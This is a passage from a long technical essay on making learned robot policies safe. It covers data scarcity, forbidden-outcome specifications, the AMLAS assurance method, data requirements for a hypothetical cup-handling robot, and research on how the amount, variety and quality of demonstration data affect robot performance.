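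Little has changed by Goldberg's strict count. Xiaomi's real-robot recordings come to less than a year, and Nvidia's four years include gripper recordings made without a robot. If human video counts, Dyna Robotics has reduced the gap from a factor of 100,000 to roughly 900. Goldberg doubted that video could supply precise enough movements, but results in Dyna Robotics' own tests improved steadily as it added video, so excluding video now looks too strict. The assumption that data is collected at a constant speed matters even more. If collection began at one year of data per year and doubled annually, it would pass 100,000 years of data after 17 years. The 100,000-year figure is a useful measure of how scarce robot data was in 2025 but a poor forecast.

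Goldberg expects end-to-end models to win eventually and asks how to get there sooner. He proposes starting with robots that can already do one job well enough to justify their cost. These robots would combine learned parts with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules, for tasks such as motion planning, that engineers can understand, test and replace one at a time. The robots record data while they work, and their makers use it to improve them and move on to neighbouring tasks.

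His main example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data, about 27 times as much as Xiaomi's robots recorded in homes. But the data repeats the same short task, at about seven seconds per package, and a robot could probably learn little about kitchens from it. The machines also drop a package a few times an hour, which is tolerable in a warehouse.

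The safety advantage is that robots can gather experience where mistakes do little harm. This partly answers the earlier worry that developers find rare faults fastest once thousands of robots are already among people. But experience from a sorting machine can't reveal faults that occur only around children, because the machine never operates near them.

### Writing down only what must not happen

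The most serious objection to this approach is that nobody can fully specify "tidy the kitchen". Whether half a sandwich is rubbish or someone's lunch depends on the household, and even the people who live there may disagree.

Defenders of specification can accept this and reply that safety requires only a list of forbidden outcomes. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* asks regulators to state explicitly what would be bad, because people rarely write down what any human operator would know never to do. The paper also shows why prohibitions aren't enough by themselves. An air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, so the specification must include a minimum level of service. Likewise, a robot that handles cups could avoid breaking any by never moving. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when the robot is holding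 a pan of hot oil.

The reply works well for force, speed and separation, because sensors can measure all three and a program can compare each with a limit. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest enforcing limits on force and speed even when a user tries to exceed them, and using a robot's reaction and braking times to calculate how far it must stay from a barrier.

The same kind of calculation exposes a mistake in the cup robot's own specification, which requires it to stop within 0.2 seconds once a hand comes within 30 cm. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second and a child reaches towards it at 1.5. In the worst case, the arm keeps its full speed until the end of the 0.2 seconds, and the gap shrinks by

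$$(1 + 1.5) \times 0.2 = 0.5 \text{ metres}.$$

The arm would hit the hand. Slowing the arm wouldn't prevent the collision, since the hand alone covers 30 cm in that time. The distance must increase, and an engineer can discover this on paper before anyone builds the robot.

The reply is much weaker where the danger depends on what objects are and how people use them. A robot that pours bleach into a mug may use the same force, speed and distances as one that pours water. A rule against it needs the concepts of poison and of a container people drink from, which brings back the grounding problem. Rules against throwing away someone's tablets while tidying, or leaving hot tea where a toddler can reach it, have the same problem. The maker could sometimes substitute a cruder rule, such as never opening anything kept under the sink, but that would also stop the robot from using the cleaning products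 stored there.

Otherwise, a learned classifier has to recognise the bleach. If it does so 99 times in 100, a perfectly verified rule that relies on it will still let through one in every 100 dangerous pours. Engineers can fix this only by improving the classifier and the examples it learned from.

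## The case for treating training data as requirements

If the only way to stop a robot from pouring bleach into a mug is to improve the examples it learned from, engineers have good reason to check those examples as carefully as they would a specification. Banks and Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, proposed checking training data this way in 2019.

In aircraft software engineering, high-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements state how it must do it, in enough detail for a programmer to write the code. A trained network has no low-level requirements, so Banks and Ashmore treat its training data as an abstract form of them.

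### Nine areas of confidence

DO-178C, a key safety document for aircraft software, lists seven qualities that engineers verify in low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore looked for properties of training data that would serve the same purposes, and arrived at nine:

| Engineers need confidence that the data | In place of low-level requirements that are |
|---|---|
| D1: relates to the intent of the high-level requirements | traceable; algorithmically correct |
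| D2: does not contain bias | algorithmically correct |
| D3: is sufficient | compliant with the high-level requirements |
| D4: is correct in form and meaning | accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct |
| D5: covers both normal and abnormal conditions | compliant with the high-level requirements |
| D6: is self-consistent | accurate and consistent |
| D7: conforms to standards | in conformity with standards |
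| D8: is compatible with the target computer | compatible with the target computer |
| D9: is verifiable | verifiable |

Banks and Ashmore infer from this mapping that the nine areas are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, but the mapping doesn't quite show that all nine are needed. Six of them (D1, D3, D4, D7, D8 and D9) would replace all seven qualities, but an engineer who stopped there would ignore bias, sensor faults and contradictions in the data. A fictional example in the same paper is a better argument for including the other three.

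In the example, an unmanned aircraft has to detect when it has landed on a rough strip. A switch that responds to weight on the wheels, the kind of condition that failed at Warsaw, wouldn't work there. Instead, a network uses vertical and horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The developers record a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various weather, then use a generative tool to produce data for many more landings from these recordings.

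If most of the recorded landings took place in fair weather, the tool will amplify that bias. Where the data is sparse, the operator may have to restrict the aircraft's use until the developers have recorded more landings. To cover sensor faults, the developers include landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates touchdown. They leave out simultaneous failures of three sensors, because nobody could reasonably expect the system to cope with those.

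Self-consistency is the most interesting of the nine. In a very smooth landing on wet ground, stray reflections may make the altimeter read too high while the accelerometers register almost nothing. The readings then look like flight but are labelled "landing". If flight and such a landing produce the same readings, recording more landings won't help, and the engineers may have to add another sensor. They will have found a fault in the hardware design by reviewing the data, before anyone has built the aircraft.

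The cup robot could have the same problem. Suppose its cameras can't see fingers behind a mug. Recordings with and without fingers then contain identical images but opposite commands. A policy trained on squared error would learn something in between, such as closing the gripper halfway. A policy that can represent several possible actions would pick one more or less at random.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

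Preparing data is only one part of producing a trained network. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the work into four stages. In data management, developers collect, label and, if necessary, augment the examples. In model learning, they choose a type of model and a loss function, then train the model. In model verification, they test the trained model on separate data or prove properties of it. In model deployment, they build the model into a system, monitor it and update it. If verification fails, they return to the data or the training. The running system also supplies new data.

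Ashmore and colleagues point out that "validation" has two meanings. Machine-learning developers use it for the frequent checks they run on their own model during training, while software engineers use it for an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A robot maker who buys a "validated" policy should ask which of the two the supplier has done.

Researchers at the University of York built a safety method around this lifecycle, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published it as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) revised it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. The method has six stages, and each one adds a claim and its evidence to the safety case:

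| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The learned component meets its safety requirements in a stated environment | Descriptions of the system, component and environment, plus everything below |
| 2. Safety requirements | The measurable requirements for the model keep the intent of the component's requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data requirements are sufficient, and the data meets them | A justification report, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks of the data |
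| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | A development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs absent from its development | Independent tests, formal proofs or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the whole system | Integration tests, hardware checks and monitoring |

This takes a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process. All of it depends on the assumption, stated in the first stage, that someone has already analysed the hazards of the whole system and given the learned component the right safety requirements.

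In the data stage, engineers write requirements for four qualities. Relevance means that the data matches the place where the system will work and the equipment it will use. Accuracy means that the recordings and labels are correct. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which a model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of majority vote. Completeness means that the data covers the range of conditions in which the system will work. Balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. One model for predicting kidney failure was trained on data in which 93.6 per cent of patients were men, although doctors would use it for women too.

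Real data rarely meets such requirements in full, so engineers must also record and justify the shortfalls. Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a stop-sign detector for British roads. Its training images come from Germany, so the team removes those showing signs that Britain doesn't use. The images were taken with a different camera from the one on the car, so the team argues that the two perform comparably. Too few images show heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic images that do. Each decision is reasonable but could be wrong, and a reviewer can find it in the log and challenge it.

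A separate team collects the verification data and hides it from the developers. A developer who saw a failing image could train the model on it and fix that failure without fixing similar ones. The verification team also tries to make the model fail, so it collects more hard cases than the system would normally meet. For the stop-sign detector, the team can increase simulated fog until performance falls below the required level, then compare that fog density with the worst fog the car is expected to meet. The University of York's online body of knowledge for robot safety sets similar objectives. Its *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* calls for coverage of all operating scenarios, and its *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* calls for test data that does not overlap with the training data.

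The stop-sign detector has to run on a small computer in the car, which stores the network's numbers less precisely than the developers' computers do. The team must therefore also repeat the verification on that hardware.

### Data requirements for the cup robot

One of the cup robot's hazards is that its gripper could close on someone's fingers. A safety requirement for the policy might be:

> While any part of a hand is within 10 cm of the gripper's fingers, the policy shall not command them to close.

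The team would add a tolerable failure rate and list the conditions in which the requirement must hold. Suppose it picks five factors with four values each:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Object | mug, glass, paper cup, child's beaker |
| Lighting | daylight, ceiling light, dim lamp, low sun |
| Clutter | bare table, a few items, crowded table, cup half hidden |
| Hand | adult's, child's, in an oven glove, under a tea towel |
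| Moment the hand enters | before the arm moves, early in the reach, late in the reach, as the gripper starts to close |

For relevance, the team could require recordings from real kitchens, made with the cameras and gripper of the robot that the company will sell.

Accuracy takes more thought, because the "label" in a demonstration is whatever the operator commanded. If an operator takes a quarter of a second to react to a hand, the gripper will keep closing for about 12 recorded pairs after the hand appears. Behaviour cloning treats all 12 as correct. The data requirements could therefore include correcting or deleting every pair in which a hand is within 10 cm and the command is still to close.

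For completeness, the number of combinations is

$$4^5 = 1{,}024.$$

Recording every combination once is manageable, because at 20 seconds each it takes less than six hours, not counting the time to set up each scene. But the number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with four values each would give more than a million combinations and over 5,800 hours of recordings. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations for a classifier of 43 road signs with only three further factors, and accept that most practical systems can't cover every combination. They want engineers to look for the gaps systematically and explain why each is tolerable.

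Software testers often use a shortcut called pairwise coverage. Instead of every full combination, they make sure that each value of one factor occurs at least once with each value of every other factor. The five factors form 10 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 combinations of values, so the team has to cover

$$\binom{5}{2} \times 4^2 = 160$$

pairs of values. A single recording covers 10 of these, because it has one value for each factor. The team therefore needs at least 16 recordings, and a well-chosen set of 16 is enough.

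However, such a set of 16 recordings contains only 160 of the 640 combinations of three values. For example, it has exactly one recording of a glass in low sun, with only one of the four kinds of hand. If that hand is an adult's, the set has no recording of a child's fingers behind a glass with the sun glaring through it, which may well be the hardest case for the cameras. A well-chosen set of 64 recordings would cover every combination of three values but still omit 960 of the 1,024 full combinations.

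The shortcut also suits testing better than training. In ordinary software, one run can expose a faulty combination because the same code will fail the same way next time, but a policy may learn almost nothing from one recording. Suppose the team adds the 16 recordings to the robot's original 500 demonstrations, and a hand is near the gripper for two seconds in each. At 50 pairs a second, those moments make up 1,600 of the dataset's 516,000 pairs, or about 0.3 per cent of the weight in the training objective.

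A balance requirement should therefore set a minimum share for these pairs, which the team can meet by recording more of them or by sampling them more often. It should also specify recordings without a hand in the same lighting and clutter, or the policy might learn to associate dim light with a hand. Nobody can calculate what share would make the robot safe. Paterson and colleagues say that how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective is still an open question.

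### Conditions nobody listed

Full coverage of the five factors would provide no evidence about a sixth. The table for the cup robot doesn't include a prosthetic hand, a reflection in a kettle or a toddler reaching up from below. The team could therefore report full coverage and still have missed a situation in which someone is injured.

Defenders of the method can answer that hazard analysis has always had this limit, and that AMLAS has ways to find missing factors. The verification team looks for failures independently, and engineers return to earlier stages when the team finds one. The search also continues after deployment. Paterson and colleagues describe software that helps diagnose prostate cancer. Its use in clinics revealed a hazard the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, so the engineers returned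 to the hazard analysis.

That is a fair answer for a diagnostic aid whose output a doctor checks. A cup robot in a home may have nobody watching it, so the first sign of a missing factor could be a crushed finger. A missing factor also matters more for a learned policy than for a simple programmed rule. A rule that stops the arm when any object comes too close works for a prosthetic hand even if nobody thought of one, but a policy trained to recognise hands may not.

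### Good data and bad behaviour

The policy could still close on a finger even if the team did list everything that matters and its data met every requirement, because training only makes a network's errors on the data small on average. Hawkins and colleagues accept that data alone can't guarantee safety, and claim only that it must be good enough to make a safe model possible. The later stages have to show that the developers produced one.

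Even the weaker claim is difficult to apply to a robot. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, mainly for perception and prediction. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning too, but the policy's own errors could move the arm into positions that are missing from the dataset, even if the dataset represented the kitchen perfectly.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem more directly by extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. It replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four qualities then apply mostly to the simulator, which must reproduce real physics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply the same inputs as the real sensors (relevance). The training plan must make the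 policy revisit situations often enough (balance). The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems, has also revised its wording to include systems that learn without a fixed dataset.

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, collide in no more than 10 per cent, and spend no longer than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The developers tested it from random starting positions, and so did the verification team. The verification team then started it close to an obstacle:

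| | Developers' test (1,000 trials) | General verification (500) | Starting near the obstacle (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Collided | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |

The vehicle passed the general tests but failed two requirements near the obstacle, so the team would have to return to the data stage. This illustrates why a separate team should look for hard cases. However, the drop to 57.6 per cent could be chance, since the standard error with 250 trials is about 3 percentage points.

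The example also contains a mistake that the method is supposed to prevent. The requirement limits the vehicle to 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the tests measure its average time there. The average was 15.9, but the vehicle could still have spent well over 20 steps there on many missions. Even experts on the method made this mistake in a demonstration, but a reader can notice it because the experts wrote down both the requirement and the test.

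### Robots built on pretrained models

The cup robot's maker can apply all these checks to its own few hundred demonstrations. But if the maker starts from a vision-language-action model, those demonstrations are only a tiny part of the policy's training data. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes how RT-2, for example, learned jointly from web data and robot demonstrations. Nobody selected that web data to meet safety requirements for a kitchen. Even a supplier with full access would struggle to inspect all the data. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 50 years to watch Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of hand-held recordings once.

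AMLAS allows developers to reuse data and models if they explain why the earlier use is similar enough. In the stop-sign example, the developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, because trucks and cars encounter similar scenes. A robot maker can't make that argument about pretraining data it has never seen. The 2025 version of AMLAS is also mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers, not generative ones such as large language models.

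The maker could instead treat the pretrained model as a bought-in part of unknown quality, and rely on verification and independent safeguards. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this, since a conventional backup can reduce the evidence needed for the component it backs up, as at Sizewell B. This is sensible engineering, but it means that assurance depends mostly on testing and conventional design rather than on the training data.

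Pretraining also makes gaps in the maker's data a less reliable guide to gaps in the robot's behaviour. A policy may recognise an oven glove that appears in none of the maker's demonstrations, just as RT-2 recognised Taylor Swift. The maker therefore has to test the robot both where its data is complete and where it is incomplete, because it can't assume success or failure in either case.

Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to such systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates, on the grounds that engineers originally designed safety cases for deterministic systems developed from specifications. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives a car in a simulator.

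Yu and colleagues are mainly concerned that a passenger can give the car a dangerous instruction, such as telling it to reverse when someone is behind it. AMLAS doesn't address this hazard. They list nine driving situations, including overtaking, reversing and crossing an intersection. They then build one argument that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and another that it accepts safe ones, since a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

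Neither argument relies on claims about the training data. The maker of a cup robot could do the same by listing instructions such as "clear the table" in situations where a child is holding one of the cups. It would then have to show that the robot waits for the child to let go, whatever recordings its supplier used to train it.

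## How the amount, variety and quality of data change behaviour

A maker that wants its robot to wait until a child lets go of a cup can record operators doing this and retrain the policy with those recordings. Before relying on this method, the maker needs to know how much new recordings change a robot's behaviour, and whether anyone can predict the change. To find out, researchers train several policies that differ only in their data, then test each one on a real or simulated robot. They usually measure how well the robot completes a task such as pouring water or folding shorts. They don't measure harm to people, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the robot is safer.

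### Scaling laws

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked for a formula linking the amount of data to a robot's performance. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Their two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad, with a separate policy for each. In the central experiment, they recorded each task in 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each. They trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 places, then tested them in eight new places with new objects. Testers awarded points for each step, and a perfect run scored 1.

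The gap between the robot's average score and 1 roughly followed a power law. If $X$ is the number of places and $Y$ is the gap, then

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}, \qquad \ln Y = \ln \beta + \alpha \ln X,$$

where $\alpha$ is negative. Doubling the number of places always shrinks the gap by the same proportion, whether the robot starts with data from 2 places or 200. The law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers can fit it to small datasets and extend it to larger ones.

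Lin and colleagues did this for the mouse task and predicted that a score of 0.99 would take data from 1,191 places, each with its own mouse. With 32 places, the robot scored about 0.93. The gap would have to shrink from 0.067 to 0.01, so

$$\alpha \approx -\frac{\ln(0.067/0.01)}{\ln(1{,}191/32)} \approx -0.53.$$

At this rate, halving the gap takes nearly four times as many places. Four people recorded enough data for two tasks in one afternoon, with 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places per task. At that pace, they could record the mouse task in 1,191 places in about 19 afternoons, provided they could find enough places and mice. But a score of 0.999 would take roughly 95,000 places, and a robot that handles glasses around children may need an even higher score.

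The prediction is also fragile because it extends a line through six points to 37 times as many places as the team had tried. Lin and colleagues left testing it to future work. Some of the gap to a perfect score may come from problems that data from more places can't fix, such as small errors in the recordings. The law would then need an extra constant, $Y_\infty$, giving $Y = \beta X^{\alpha} + Y_\infty$, but six points are too few to estimate it. If $Y_\infty$ were 0.02, the score would never exceed 0.98 however much data the team collected, and this might not be visible in results from 32 places.

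Average scores can hide failures too. In the team's test of its method on towel folding, the robot scored 0.95 but completed only 87.5 per cent of its attempts, because partly successful attempts earn points. For pouring water, the success rate averaged 85 per cent across the eight new places, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. A family that bought such a robot might therefore find it much less reliable than the average suggests.

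Lin and colleagues found no comparable law for the number of demonstrations in each place. In one experiment with over 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places, performance levelled off at about 800. They recommend about 50 demonstrations per place for tasks of similar difficulty. On this evidence, the cup robot's 500 demonstrations would be more useful if they came from ten kitchens rather than one. This is a reason for data requirements to specify coverage rather than hours of recording.

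The team also considered measuring how closely a policy's predicted movements matched recordings held back from training, which would take far less work than testing a robot. But this error, which is the kind behaviour cloning minimises, often didn't correlate with real-world performance, so a maker has to run the robot to find out how new data has changed its behaviour.

### Which kinds of variety help

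Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, tested whether more variety is always better. They used AgiBot World, a collection of over a million recordings from a single type of robot. From it they drew three pretraining sets of equal size, each a tenth of the whole. They pretrained the same model on each set, fine-tuned it on the same data, and tested it on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich:

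| Recordings in the pretraining set | Limited variety of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| From a tenth of the scenes, chosen at random | Scenes | 0.33 |
| From the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests | Skills | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | Neither | 0.46 |

The middle row is surprising because the robot did worse with that set than with the most varied one, even though more of the recordings showed skills that the tests needed (71 per cent, compared with 59 per cent). A company that pretrained its cup robot only on recordings of cups might likewise get worse results than if it had used more varied recordings.

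Scene variety mattered most when the testers changed the objects and surroundings. In those tests, the policy trained on few scenes scored 0.13 below the one trained on the most varied data, while the policy trained on few skills scored 0.08 below it. Lin and colleagues also found it valuable to record data in many places.

Shi and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining data while keeping it diverse. The average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. This is consistent with the plateau that Lin and colleagues found, because Lin's extra demonstrations came from the same places, while Shi's added new scenes and objects.

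Shi and colleagues fitted a power law to the four scores and found an excellent correlation of −0.99. One of the points is questionable, though. Zero can't appear on a logarithmic axis, so for the model without pretraining they substituted the number of fine-tuning demonstrations. The exponent is also tiny, at −0.08, so halving the remaining gap would take

$$2^{1/0.08} \approx 5{,}800$$

times as much data. The three points with pretraining suggest a factor closer to 1,000, which is still more than anyone is likely to collect soon. A law can be regular enough to make predictions and still predict very slow progress. It also describes an average over tasks, and a single task can depart from it abruptly, as DYNA-2 did when it learned to turn a key in a lockbox.

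Shi and colleagues found that a model can do without training data from many types of robot. They compared two versions of one model, one trained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 types of robot, and the other on AgiBot World, which covers only one. They then fine-tuned both for a robot arm that appeared only in Open X-Embodiment. With 125 demonstrations per simulated task, the version trained on many types did slightly better. With 250 the two were level, and with more the version trained on one type did better. On a different, real robot, the version trained on one type scored 0.43 on average against 0.38, though it was worse at folding shorts. The two collections also differ in quality and consistency, so the experiment does not show that training on many types of robot does harm.

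Adding cameras increases variety without requiring more demonstrations. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning*, filmed each simulated demonstration from up to five positions and treated each view as a separate example. The robot used only the front camera in testing. On a task called Square, in which the robot puts a square nut on a rod, training on 25 demonstrations filmed by five cameras gave a success rate of 42 per cent. With one camera, it took 50 demonstrations to reach the same rate.

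The extra views were 15 degrees away from the front camera. When Xie and colleagues used side and top cameras instead, the success rate hardly changed, and with 50 demonstrations it fell from 42 to 40 per cent. Those images presumably differed too much from what the robot saw in use. Variety seems to help when it covers the conditions a robot will meet, or conditions close to them, and this coverage is required under the relevance requirement in AMLAS.

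Xie and colleagues also moved the camera after training. For a policy that had learned to pick up a can from 25 demonstrations, the success rates were:

| Training data | Front camera | Camera 15° to the left | Camera 15° higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera only | 54% | 7% | 5% |
| Five cameras | 68% | 66% | 77% |

The second policy was trained on five camera positions, including both new ones, so the bottom row shows the benefit of covering those positions, not that the policy can cope with any camera angle. Judging by the top row, a policy that had worked for months in a home might start failing almost every time if someone knocked the cup robot's camera by 15 degrees.

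### What an operator's skill is worth

Some operators are much better at steering a robot than others. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters, using public recordings of two simulated tasks, Square and moving a can. The people who made the recordings had labelled two experienced operators "Better" and two inexperienced ones "Worse".

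Guo and colleagues calculated that, on Square with a time limit of 25 seconds, a policy needs 1.55 times as many Worse demonstrations as Better ones to reach the same success rate. It therefore takes about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones.

Much of this difference came from the time limit. Worse demonstrations lasted nearly twice as long as Better ones, and the policies that learned from them were slow too. With 100 demonstrations, the Worse policies succeeded in 35 per cent of attempts within 25 seconds and 52 per cent within 100 seconds, while the Better policies improved only from 55 to 57 per cent. The longer limit reduced the ratio of Better to Worse success rates from 1.55 to 1.11 on Square, but only from 1.88 to 1.61 for the can, so slowness explains only part of the difference.

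Some operators may be slow for safety reasons. An operator who hesitates whenever a child's hand comes near would produce long recordings, and a developer who judged operators by success within 25 seconds might discard those recordings.

Mixing the two groups had a cost of its own. Suppose that each Worse demonstration keeps its value of $1/1.55$ of a Better one when a developer combines them. A set with equal numbers from each group would then have an average value per demonstration of

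$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{1.55} \approx 0.82,$$

and would need $1/0.82 \approx 1.22$ times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set. In fact, it needed 13 per cent more than that. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the mixed policies even did worse than the all-Worse ones, succeeding in 47 per cent of attempts instead of 52. Nobody could have predicted this by measuring each group separately and averaging.

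Guo and colleagues tested whether the sampling method caused the extra loss in performance. Ordinary training draws moments at random from all the recordings, so longer recordings count for more. In the half-and-half set, Worse demonstrations made up 66 per cent of the training sequences. When the team retrained the policies with equal weight for each demonstration, the extra loss barely changed (14 per cent, against 15 per cent with ordinary sampling in the same experiment).

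Adding Worse demonstrations to a Better set helped in all four cases the team tested. A developer should therefore probably keep the recordings it already has, even if its next budget would be better spent on skilled operators. On Square with the 25-second limit, replacing Better operators with Worse ones would save money only if the Worse operators earned less than a third as much per hour. These figures come from four operators and two simulated tasks, so other teams should use the same method to work out their own.

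Shi and colleagues offer a likely explanation for why mixing different people's demonstrations hurts performance. Suppose two people move a cup to a rack along the same path, but one moves twice as fast. In one second, the fast operator reaches the rack while the slow one gets halfway. A policy that predicts a second of movement at a time then has two right answers for the same picture. To reduce this ambiguity, Shi and colleagues trained a small network to predict the usual speed for each situation, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match it. They kept differences in route, because passing an obstacle on the left or right may be equally valid.

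Using the adjusted recordings in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53. This matched the score from 2.5 times as much pretraining data without the adjustment. A maker might still want to keep some differences in speed for safety. If an operator slowed down for a good reason that the camera didn't capture, averaging the speeds could remove that caution.

### Weighting good and bad recordings

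Developers usually have a few recordings that closely match their robot's job and many more that don't. They can choose a weight for each dataset, just as the cup robot's training objective gives each situation a share. In 2024, Hejna and colleagues published Re-Mix, a method for choosing these weights automatically. As Shi and colleagues note, it uses group distributionally robust optimisation, which tries to improve a policy on the datasets where it does worst:

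1. Train a reference policy on an ordinary mixture and record its loss on each dataset.
2. Train a second policy and keep raising the weight of any dataset on which its loss is far above the reference policy's.
3. Average the weights over this training run and use them to train the final policy.

In symbols, with $p_k$ for the weight of dataset $k$, the second step approximates

$$\min_\theta \max_p \sum_k p_k \big[L_k(\theta) - L_k(\theta_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

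Some recordings are so erratic that no policy could predict them. Subtracting the reference loss keeps these recordings from getting most of the weight.

Re-Mix spares developers a lot of guesswork, but it won't find the recordings that matter for safety. If the cup robot's policy predicted movements near a hand about as well as the reference policy, the method would not increase the weight of those recordings, even if both policies occasionally closed the gripper on someone's fingers. The method also relies on prediction loss, and prediction error often failed to track real performance in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

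A single weight also treats everything in a dataset as equally useful. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, propose using different parts of a poor demonstration differently. Their method is for diffusion policies, which start with random movements and remove the randomness step by step. During training, the computer adds noise to a recorded movement $A_0$,

$$A_t = A_0 + \sigma_t Z,$$

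where $Z$ is random and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise. The network learns to recover the original movement. When there is a lot of noise, only the general route is still recognisable, so the network learns about routes. When there is little, it learns fine details such as how to close the gripper.

An inexperienced operator may choose a sensible route to the rack but move shakily along it. Wei and colleagues would use that recording only at high noise levels, where the shaking disappears. A recording of a different task may show a good grasp but the wrong destination, so they would use it only at low noise levels. A result from earlier work on image generation supports the high-noise rule. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions of good and poor movements, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the same distributions after adding noise, then

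$$d_{TV}(p_t, q_t) \le d_{TV}(p, q)\,\frac{D}{2\sigma_t}.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two movements. With enough noise, good and poor demonstrations look almost the same, so the policy no longer learns bad behaviour from the poor ones.

Wei and colleagues trained policies on good demonstrations of the intended tasks and on Open X-Embodiment, whose quality varies widely. On two real-world tasks, their method outperformed ordinary weighting by up to 33 per cent. It also kept improving as they added poor data, while ordinary weighting stopped improving. They needed to change only the part of the program that selects training examples.

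### Labelled mistakes in π0.7

π0.7 learned from poor recordings as well as good ones, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Training left out all these labels for 15 per cent of examples and sometimes omitted just one, so the policy could also run without them. In use, the operators request a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent or so of the recordings of that task reached.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked their human demonstrations by quality and speed, then made four datasets containing the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. On each dataset, they trained one model with labels and one without. Performance with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, although the average quality of the data fell, whereas larger datasets could make the robot worse when the labels were left out.

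So the same recordings can help one policy and harm another, depending on how developers use them. This makes it hard to predict a robot's behaviour from an inventory of its data, because the inventory would be almost the same for both policies.

Ai and colleagues removed either the labels or the robots' own recorded attempts from training, then compared performance on laundry, espresso making and box building. Either change made the robot worse on every task, most noticeably in successes per hour.

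They also tested the value of variety by comparing a model trained without the 20 per cent of the robot data that had the widest range of tasks with one trained without a random 20 per cent. The model without the most varied data did much worse on short, unfamiliar tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones or scooping rice into a cooker. Both models had the same amount of data, so the difference must have come from which recordings were missing. The result agrees with those of Lin and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, even though the model and robots were different.

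The robot sometimes did a task in a way that no demonstration of it had shown. Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold a shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its recordings of laundry came from other, mostly smaller robots. Human operators of a smaller robot often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 kept the gripper vertical, which suited those arms better. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten expert operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. An engineer who had watched every laundry recording would still not have known how the arms would move.

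### Instructions that go against the data

Ai and colleagues also tested whether instructions could overcome habits like always putting cups on the rack. In π0.7's training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the team told the robot to do the opposite. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the data only showed food being moved from fridge to microwave. Earlier models mostly repeated the behaviour in their training data, but π0.7 followed the new instructions much more often.

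For the microwave task, the robot needed both the instruction and generated pictures of the intended result. A separate model, trained on images and video from the web, produced these pictures. Data from outside robotics can therefore offset a bias in the robot recordings.

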